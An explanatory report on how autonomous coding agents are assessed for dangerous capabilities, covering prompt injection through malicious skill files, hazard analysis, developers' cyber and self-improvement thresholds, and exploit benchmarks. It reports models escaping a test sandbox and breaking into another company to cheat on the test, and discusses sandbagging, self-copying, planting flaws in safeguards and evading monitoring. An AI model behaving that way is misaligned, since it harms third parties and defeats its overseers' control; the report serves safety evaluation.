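# Assessing the risks of autonomous coding agents: which dangerous capabilities matter and how they are tested

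## What a coding agent is and why its risks differ from a chatbot's

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read, write and run software over many steps. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works towards it on a computer, often with nobody checking each step. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. A chatbot may use the same model, but it returns only text, which a person must act on before anything else changes. Developers, governments and independent testers assess coding agents for dangerous capabilities because an agent that can write software and operate a computer without help may also be able to break into other computers, with or without being told to.

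By late 2026 these agents are everyday tools. On GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*, 2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These are the companies' own counts, and they measure activity rather than how useful the resulting software is.

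### The agent loop

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. (Engineers also call this software a harness.) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in OpenAI's product:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, which contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
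2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a certain command.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the scaffold runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it.

A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The agent's closing message may be one sentence long, and Bolin points out that the main output is often the code the agent wrote or changed on the user's machine.

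A model needs very little software to act as an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a scaffold of roughly 100 lines, with the command line as its only tool. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, but it suggests that the power to act is easy to add. Restraints are a separate part of the scaffold, and they vary far more. Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex has a set of rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which restricts commands' access to files and the network.

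Scaffolds also differ in how many tools they include. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared thirteen open-source scaffolds and found that the number ranged from 0 to 37. An assessment therefore covers one pairing of model and scaffold, and somebody else can put the same model into a scaffold with better tools or fewer restraints.

### Repairing a failing test

Programmers write tests, short pieces of code that check whether the rest of a program behaves as it should. When a test starts to fail, a programmer with a code-completion tool runs the test, reads the error, opens the file that seems to be at fault and begins to type. The tool suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects before running the test again. The tool only makes the suggestion and receives no report of whether it worked.

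A programmer using an agent types "fix the failing tests" and waits. According to Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works*, the agent will likely run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to verify the fix.

Real repairs often require routine steps outside that outline. If the error comes from a missing library, the agent can call a package manager, which downloads the library from a public collection and installs it. If the test also needs a database, the agent may find the password in a settings file and connect. Once the tests pass, the agent can record the change in the project's history and, if the user has asked, publish it to the shared repository, where other automatic systems may build and release the result. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could, including package managers,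 version control and scripts.

A setting determines how many of the agent's actions a person sees in advance. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in a different mode, where a classifier (a second automatic system) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without consulting the user.

### Where the risks part from a chatbot's

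A person can catch a chatbot's bad command before running it, but an agent's scaffold may run the same command at once. Some mistakes are easy to reverse, since Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot do the same for actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments. A bad edit to the source file in the example takes a minute to undo, but a company may lose its records if an agent deletes a table in a live database.

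The database let the agent in because the password was valid. An agent works with its user's access, and the systems it connects to usually cannot distinguish it from the user. A chatbot without tools has no credentials. A scaffold's restrictions may not cover everything the agent can reach. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the product's own command tool, and that any outside tools a user connects must provide their own protection.

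The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to make a rare error. Suppose, for illustration, that one step in a thousand does some damage. The chance of at least one damaging step is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, over a run of 300 steps, and about 59% across three such runs in parallel. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which isn't quite true, because a misunderstanding at the start can spoil everything after it. Agents can also lose instructions during long runs. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic says detailed instructions from early in the session may then disappear, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. For example, an agent told at the start to "leave the live database alone" could lose that instruction halfway through the job.

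Even so, users are giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

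An agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers. In the example it read an error message and perhaps the new library's notes, and on another day it might read a bug report from a member of the public. All of this goes into the same prompt as the user's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material to divert the agent from its user's task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skill files, the instruction folders that users download to teach an agent a particular kind of job. In a controlled setting, two agents were given 2,826 skill files, each containing a harmful command. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI went along with the command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code between 72% and 74%. An agent explicitly recognised the danger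 in only 1.99% of runs. The files were artificial and only two agents were tested, so the rates may not hold for other products. But when the attack failed, it was usually because the agent passed over the planted step or mentioned it without acting on it, which a user can hardly rely on as a defence.

Finally, the skill an agent uses to repair software can also be used to attack it. An agent has to find a vulnerability (a security flaw) before it can patch it, and an attacker has to do the same search before breaking in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. A chatbot can explain such a flaw, but an agent can also try something against the program, read the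 result and try again. It is hard to see how a developer could remove an agent's ability to attack software without also removing the repair ability that customers pay for, so much of the protection has to come from controlling who uses the skill and on what.

### From judging suggestions to judging actions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the first substantial safety analysis of a code-writing model, predates all of these agents. It presented OpenAI's Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions from a description. (OpenAI reused the name for its agent in 2025.) The researchers ran each function against tests. The largest model solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, and 72.3% when one success in a hundred attempts was enough. Each extra operation in a description cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, so the model did poorly on tasks with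 several parts.

A model like that could not have repaired much on its own, and the paper's hazard analysis assumed that a person would decide whether to run the code. The main risks it identified were that programmers would rely too heavily on the model's suggestions and that some of those suggestions would be insecure. It recommended that qualified people review the code before running it, and concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". *Assessing the safety risks of software written by artificial intelligence* (Raterink, 2021), an outside assessment from the time, also listed social bias, help for cybercriminals and the effect on jobs, but no risks that involved the tool running code by itself.

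*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on twelve tasks. The researchers, at ARC Evals (now METR), built the agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, using much the same loop as today's products. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's login details with a deceptive email; the student had consented, and the testers intercepted the messages. In many cases a human overseer checked actions with outside effects before they went ahead. Graders marked each task complete, partly complete or not complete according to what the agent had achieved. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. They could draw up a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they could not overcome the difficulties they met along the way. The paper warns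 against treating these results as the limit of what the models can do, because better scaffolds or further training could produce a more capable agent from the same model.

Tests of this kind can give different results from question-and-answer tests. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that the model was good at programming and answering questions but struggled to work as an agent, "instead preferring to act as a chatbot". A more elaborate scaffold improved its performance significantly.

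### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The Codex paper called a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task but "chooses" not to do it, and distinguished this from lacking the ability. For example, when a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could otherwise produce, even when told to write correct code, and the gap widened in larger models. Kinniment and colleagues made a similar distinction when their agents refused parts of a task. In the email task alone, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. Because the aim was to test ability rather than willingness, the overseers overrode the refusals and let the run continue.

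Assessments of coding agents need to distinguish capability, propensity and safeguards. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries and has suitable tools and time. Propensity is how often, under stated conditions, it does something it wasn't asked to do. Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access.

The failing test shows why capability, propensity and safeguards have to be measured differently. To learn whether the agent can find and use the database password, a tester tells it to do so and gives it every help. To learn whether it would use a password that nobody had mentioned, or rewrite the test so that a broken program passes, the tester must make an ordinary request, leave both options open and count how often it does either over many runs. To judge the safeguards, the tester switches them on and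 tries to make the agent cause harm despite them.

Confusing what a model can do with how it tends to behave leads to wrong conclusions. A model that refuses half the tasks in a hacking test will get a low score, which is weak evidence of its skill. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can train the refusals away. A high score also doesn't predict how an agent will behave in an ordinary office. CSIS gives the examples of a model that obediently helps a criminal, which is dangerous but not misaligned, and a model that breaks a rule while trying to help, which may be misaligned without being dangerous.

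The two can also coincide. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had assigned as a target. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

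## Deciding which capabilities to test and where to set the thresholds

An assessor could test a coding agent on thousands of things, most of which have no bearing on safety. One way to choose is to start with the damage an agent might do, work out who would bring it about and by which steps, and test for the skills each step requires. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. It should be set below the level at which the damage becomes a realistic prospect.

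Starting from existing tests is easier, but evaluators can then miss the harm altogether. OpenAI could not have learned from a score on the July 2026 hacking test alone that its models had broken into another company.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have long used hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms to their causes. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pressure vessel with a stuck valve. The analyst defines the system's boundary, lists the harms that matter, finds the hazards that lead to them, judges how severe and how likely each one is, and decides which need a remedy. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues applied the method to code-writing models in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They developed the framework at OpenAI for the original Codex and looked for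 technical, social, political and economic hazards.

A code model will attempt whatever a user describes, so nobody can list all its functions and the ways they might fail, as an engineer can for a valve. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore based their analysis partly on an evaluation of ability. They varied the complexity and expressivity of the specifications in the prompts and judged how well a model could understand and carry them out, relative to human ability. This matters for hazards because a model that needs every detail spelled out gives little help to someone with bad intentions and no technical knowledge.

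For an agent, the boundary has to include more than the model. In the failing-test example, it also includes the scaffold, the settings file containing the password and the live database. The agent's ability to read a password it doesn't need is then a hazard, and the harm is the loss of the company's records. The analyst can remove this hazard by moving the password, without testing the model.

### Five ways an agent can cause harm

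In the most familiar case, a person directs the agent to attack. The attacker may be a criminal with an account or, if the model is open-weight, anyone. The agent has to find a vulnerability, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and extend its access from one computer to others. Against a well-defended target, the hardest part is usually writing the exploit or recovering when something fails halfway through a long operation. Testers switch off the model's refusals and measure these skills with hacking exercises and simulated networks. They then assess how much the agent adds to what the attacker could do without it.

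An agent can also exceed its authority while doing an honest user's work. This may take little skill, because the user has already given it valid credentials, so the most important thing to measure is its propensity to take forbidden opportunities. Skill matters again when the harm depends on nobody noticing, because avoiding detection is then the hardest step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for this case. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on the job people give the system, so a company could cross this threshold by giving more permissions to a model it already has.

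An outsider can hijack an agent without an account with the company that runs it. The attacker uses prompt injection and relies on the agent's ordinary ability to run commands and send data. The hardest step is getting the agent to treat the hidden text as an instruction, although the experiment with malicious skill files suggests that this can be quite easy. The relevant measurement is the share of attacks that succeed with every safeguard switched on, including attacks by people who adapt to the defences. None of the company frameworks compared below has a threshold for hijacking, probably because the danger comes from a weakness in the product and doesn't begin at any particular level of skill.

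A fourth possibility is that the agent copies itself beyond its operator's reach, either on its own initiative or because somebody told it to. It would have to obtain computers and money, install a working copy of the model and keep it running. If the developer keeps the model's parameters secret, the hardest step is getting them out. If the model is open-weight, that step is unnecessary, and the difficulty is paying for the computers and staying online. Testers examine the stages separately and also measure how long an agent can work without help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts self-copying in a "Research Category", which the company studies without setting a threshold. Anthropic had a threshold until October 2024, when it decided that the level it had chosen didn't justify the stronger safeguards attached to it. After that, reaching the level would prompt only further evaluation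 and faster preparation.

Finally, agents may speed up AI development so much that safeguards can't keep up. The actor here is the developer, who may have no bad intentions. The agents need to design experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results. Choosing which experiments are worth months of work is probably the hardest step, since no quick check can show whether the choice was good. Testers compare agents with human experts on the same research tasks, and the developer can track its own pace of progress. Anthropic's reason for treating this as a danger in its own right is that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

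These cases can combine. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work undirected for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for a combined harm of this sort. It splits loss of control into three factors, which are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. It divides these into 13 aspects, including self-preservation, cyber capability and sandbagging (deliberately scoring below one's ability), and measures them with 29 tasks. The three factor scores are multiplied together, so a score near zero on any one factor lowers the total.

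Across 13 models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate on 400 simulated cases. When Huang and colleagues compared individual models and scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Some agreement was to be expected because they had built each scenario from one aspect of each factor. A simulation also can't show that the score would predict a real loss of control.

A developer may instead set out the path to harm as an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Much depends on the latter, because developers won't test for a path to harm that nobody has thought of.

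### Finding the costly steps in an attack

Some skills matter far more than others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to rank them. They began with more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team. From these they drew seven typical attack chains, the sequences of stages from scouting a target to doing the damage. They then chose tests for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers and where help from AI would therefore change the most.

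Some invented numbers show why this makes sense. Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 hours, 80 of them spent developing a working exploit. An agent that did everything else instantly would still leave 80 hours of work, making the attack only 1.25 times as fast. An agent that cut the exploit work to 8 hours and helped with nothing else would leave 28 hours, making the attack about 3.6 times as fast. A tester who averaged each agent's scores across all the stages could easily rank the first agent as more dangerous than the second.

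One weakness of this method is that past incidents show only which steps took the most effort for the attackers involved. An agent that can run hundreds of attempts in parallel may easily complete a step that a human team would never try. Once AI removes one bottleneck, another stage becomes the one that takes the most effort, so the analysis needs repeating as models improve.

### From stolen records to a list of tests

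A criminal might direct an agent to steal customer records from a company's network. An assessor can break this harm down into parts. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise solved by obtaining a hidden string that proves the break-in worked. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack can run from start to finish.

| Stage | Skill the agent needs | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
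| Learn which systems the company exposes | Gather information and pick out what matters | Identify the relevant machine at a fictional company |
| Get in | Find a vulnerability and write an exploit | Capture-the-flag tasks, and real flaws in isolated copies of software |
| Extend access | Make sense of an unfamiliar network and plan a route | A cyber range with several machines |
| Find the records | Search large stores of files and recognise the valuable ones | Dummy records hidden among realistic files |
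| Remove the data unnoticed | Finish the job without setting off alarms | The same range with monitoring and active defenders |

Testing the stages separately shows where an agent gets stuck, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the agent would complete the whole attack. If the agent succeeds at each of the five stages 80% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the chain in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. If it can retry each stage once, its chance of passing a stage rises to 96% and its chance of completing the chain to about 82%. But a failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, so a test that allows retries without consequences can overstate the danger. The assessor needs at least one test of the whole chain and a clear rule about retries.

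The list also depends on who is acting. An agent that already works inside the company and has access to the customer database doesn't need the capabilities in the first three rows of the table. Its skill at writing exploits adds little to the risk of theft, so the assessor should instead test whether it would take records nobody asked for, or send them out by following instructions in a planted message.

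### What the frameworks count as dangerous

Developers set thresholds for only some of the harms they can imagine. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The fixed date matters because, if a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, every release might look like a small step, even if the total change was large.

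The table gives OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. It also includes version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

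| Framework | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
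| Anthropic | No threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, or could fully automate any Google team working on AI at about the same cost |
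| EU code | No fixed level: companies must assess the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | No fixed level: self-improvement appears among the possible sources of a loss of control |

These definitions change often, so their dates matter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI's text is older, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that the framework would "evolve". OpenAI was still using the existing ratings later that year when, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it raised its GPT-6 Cyber model from High to Critical.

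### Which wording a test can settle

Testers can directly check parts of OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity, such as whether an exploit works and, from the logs, whether a person helped. But they can't determine by experiment how many systems count as "many", how well defended a "hardened" one must be, or when a strategy is "novel". When OpenAI first applied the definition to its Astra model, it relied on expert assessments as well as its own evaluations. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded only that the company could not "rule out" the Critical level.

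The High level is even looser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls it vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI could make human attackers far more effective well before it replaces them. The objection seems right for the first of the five harms, which by definition involves a person. To detect that danger, testers would have to measure people working with the agent as well as the agent alone.

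Timing is a problem for self-improvement thresholds. Anyone with good records could measure whether a new generation of model took a fifth of the usual time to develop, once everybody agreed on what a generation is. But by then the acceleration would have been under way for months, which is why OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", might give earlier warning but is much harder to test. The High level requires a comparison with an imaginary assistant, so any answer will be partly a matter of opinion.

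Anthropic has tried to define a doubled rate of progress more exactly, as two years of progress at the baseline rate made in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Gains multiply from year to year, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold.

Anthropic would still have to judge whether automation had caused the doubling. It also decided in July 2026 that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Agents could therefore do much of the research without crossing the threshold if, for example, a shortage of chips limited overall progress. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out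 that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Applying Google DeepMind's wording on cyberattacks takes even more judgement, because expected harm depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Testing the model can provide only one part of an estimate of that harm. Under the EU code, companies define their own measurable tiers of risk, so two companies can follow the code with different limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of how that company approaches this task.

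Anthropic restricts the use of its models for cyber work, despite the empty cell in its row. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that vetted security professionals can apply for fuller access. But Anthropic's policy does not state a level of hacking skill that would commit the company to such restrictions, which makes it harder for an outsider to say when the restrictions should become stricter.

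Even a well-worded threshold needs a margin for error, because models improve between rounds of tests and testers may fail to bring out their full abilities. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold safety margin, measured in the computing power used to train a model. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed figure because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. The replacement rule required a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, which leaves the distance to judgement.

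### Insecure code written by accident

None of these thresholds covers the most ordinary way a coding agent can weaken security, which is writing code with vulnerabilities. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of web applications, and then attacked the results. The best model produced working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 61% of the requests, but solutions that were both working and secure for only 10.5%.

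The second result sounds worse than it is, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. The more lasting finding is that working code can still be unsafe, and a user who checks only that the feature works won't notice the problem.

OpenAI's five criteria explain why such flaws fall outside its framework. People wrote insecure code long before 2021, so the harm isn't new. Programmers can usually repair a flaw once they find it, and a single flaw rarely causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below that level, and Anthropic likewise describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

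One objection is that many small flaws may do more damage than a rare catastrophe. Nobody knows the relevant numbers well, but suppose that agents make a billion changes to software in a year and that one in a thousand leaves an exploitable flaw. If attackers use 1% of those flaws, at an average cost of $100,000, the damage is $1 billion. If they use 10%, at an average cost of $1 million, it is $100 billion, which approaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The flaws may also be related. If one popular model makes the same mistake in thousands of programs, a single exploit could work against all of them at once.

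Agents can also find and repair flaws, including old ones that people left behind, so their net effect could be an improvement. Accidental flaws are also a poor fit for thresholds because crossing one typically leads a developer to restrict who may use a capability. That makes sense for a rare attacking skill but doesn't improve the code that everyone else receives. Better training, automatic scanning and human review address the problem more directly. A company deciding whether to let agents write its software should still measure the flaws they introduce, even if developers' frameworks leave them out.

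An agent might also introduce a flaw on purpose. OpenAI lists embedding vulnerabilities in the code of safeguards among the ways a model might undermine them. A deliberate flaw may look the same as an accidental one, so a reviewer who finds one bad line often can't tell which it is. Stronger evidence of sabotage would be a pattern over many runs, such as flaws that appear more often in security code than in equally difficult code elsewhere.

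## Testing for hacking skill on single tasks

To steal the customer records in the earlier example, an agent has to find a vulnerability in one of the company's systems and write an exploit for it. Testers usually measure this skill with single tasks, each involving one program and one goal. Attacks on whole networks need separate tests. The tasks get harder as the tester does less of the work in advance. In an easy task, the tester has planted a flaw that the agent is sure to find if it looks in the right place. In the hardest, the agent gets up-to-date software and an objective, and nobody knows whether a usable flaw exists.

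### Questions and puzzles

The cheapest test is a set of multiple-choice questions about security, which a program grades against an answer key. Guessing inflates the score, so a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about 70% if each question has four options. A high score shows knowledge of security, but not the ability to carry out an attack. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered questions well but struggled as an agent in METR's tests.

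In a capture-the-flag task, the agent gets a small program, website or file with a deliberate flaw, which it must use to find a hidden string called the flag. A script checks the string the agent submits. The flag is long and random, so it is almost impossible to guess. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have remembered a published solution or found a mistake in the tester's setup.

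Even an honest pass is weak evidence that an agent can hack real software. The author of a puzzle makes sure that a competent person can solve it in reasonable time, and the agent knows there is something to find. A browser has millions of lines of code, and there is no guarantee that it contains a flaw the agent could find in reasonable time. OpenAI used an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks to judge whether models had reached its High level for cybersecurity. It has since retired them, along with a test called CVE-Bench, because recent models do too well on both, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

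### Reproducing a known flaw

A more realistic task uses a flaw that someone has already found and fixed in real software. The agent works on the old version and has to produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw and, for instance, crashes the program. Checking this is fairly simple in principle. An automated test runs the input on both the old and fixed versions, and if only the old one fails, the input has probably triggered the right flaw.

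SEC-Bench Pro contains 183 flaws from the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, the components that run the programs embedded in web pages. Its public grader runs each proof of concept on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the latest version. OpenAI found that this grader couldn't reliably trace a failure to the right source files, which limited the scores, so it added a second agent that reads the log of the attempt and checks whether repairing those files stops the proof of concept from working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 85.4%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%. The new grader is probably more accurate, but the score now depends partly on another model's judgement.

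A pass shows that the agent can understand a large, unfamiliar codebase well enough to reach a faulty part of it, but not that the agent could do much harm there. A crash is a nuisance. Stealing something requires control of the machine, which many flaws that cause crashes never give an attacker.

### Building a working exploit

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can go from crashing software to controlling it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project, with partners at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and two other American universities. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) traces it to CyberGym, an earlier collection by some of the same people, with 1,507 tasks on historical flaws in 188 software projects. OpenAI's models were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face.

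The version in the system card has 869 tasks: 502 on ordinary programs and libraries written in C or C++, 181 on V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 186 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a compiled copy of the target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to write an exploit that runs the agent's commands on a separate, restricted machine.

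The flag is on that machine, and the system generates a new flag for each run, so the agent can't have memorised it. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw rather than a different bug or a shortcut. Agents get no credit for partial progress. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of tasks and Sol on 30.3%. OpenAI's more specialised GPT-6 Cyber later reached 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

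ExploitBench is smaller and does reward partial progress. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, and the agent receives the source code, a short description, vulnerable and repaired copies of the engine, and the patch (the change that fixed the flaw), but not an input that triggers the flaw. The grader checks for 16 abilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any command the agent chooses. The agent has five attempts at each flaw and scores 100% if any of them achieves full control. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the 16 abilities that it showed at least once across the five attempts.

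This rule makes high scores easier to reach than they look. An agent with a 50% chance of gaining full control on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). As with retries in a whole attack, the single-attempt success rate matters more when a first failure would alert the defenders.

Neither test requires the agent to find the flaw, because somebody else has already found it. Being able to exploit a known flaw is still dangerous, because a person or an agent can work backwards from a public patch to an exploit and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. ExploitBench puts the agent in almost exactly that position, but its target is only the JavaScript engine, so the agent does not have to get past the browser's further layers of protection.

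### Finding and exploiting a zero-day

When nobody knows the flaw in advance, the grader has no known answer to compare with, so it checks the effect of the attack. The tester specifies a result that should be impossible without a break-in, such as reading a protected file, and a program checks whether it has happened. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench does this with flags. Its 22 challenges involve software similar to the components that isolate and filter the company's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

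Even when a program can confirm that a break-in worked, it may take an expert to notice that the target was unrealistic. For the system card, OpenAI asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Specialists could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. Astra had access to the web and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for the browser, but the specialists then discovered that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to make the exploit work on that release. It broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

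These successes show that Astra can do the whole job alone on at least some important targets, but OpenAI gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often it would succeed on others. Failures are even harder to interpret, because an agent that finds nothing in a week may lack skill, or the software may contain nothing to find.

FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the success rate because it has 226 challenges. They use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and the agent gets an objective that can be checked automatically. Irregular planted no flaws and has no particular solution in mind. Some challenges require a new vulnerability, but others can be solved with a known one in a realistic configuration, so a pass doesn't always mean the agent found a zero-day.

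Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the share of challenges that OpenAI's two models solved:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. The improvement is large at every level below Elite, but the difficulty levels look unreliable. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular assigned the levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and what is difficult for a person evidently isn't always difficult for a model. Assessors should therefore be wary of a threshold that depends on reaching "Hard".

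The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with an independent 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷).

Irregular's individual cases show more clearly what a pass involves. In one, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands with the privileges of the database server. In another, it took over the process running a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape. On an up-to-date mobile phone, Astra found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. All of these count as passes, although the damage they could do differs greatly.

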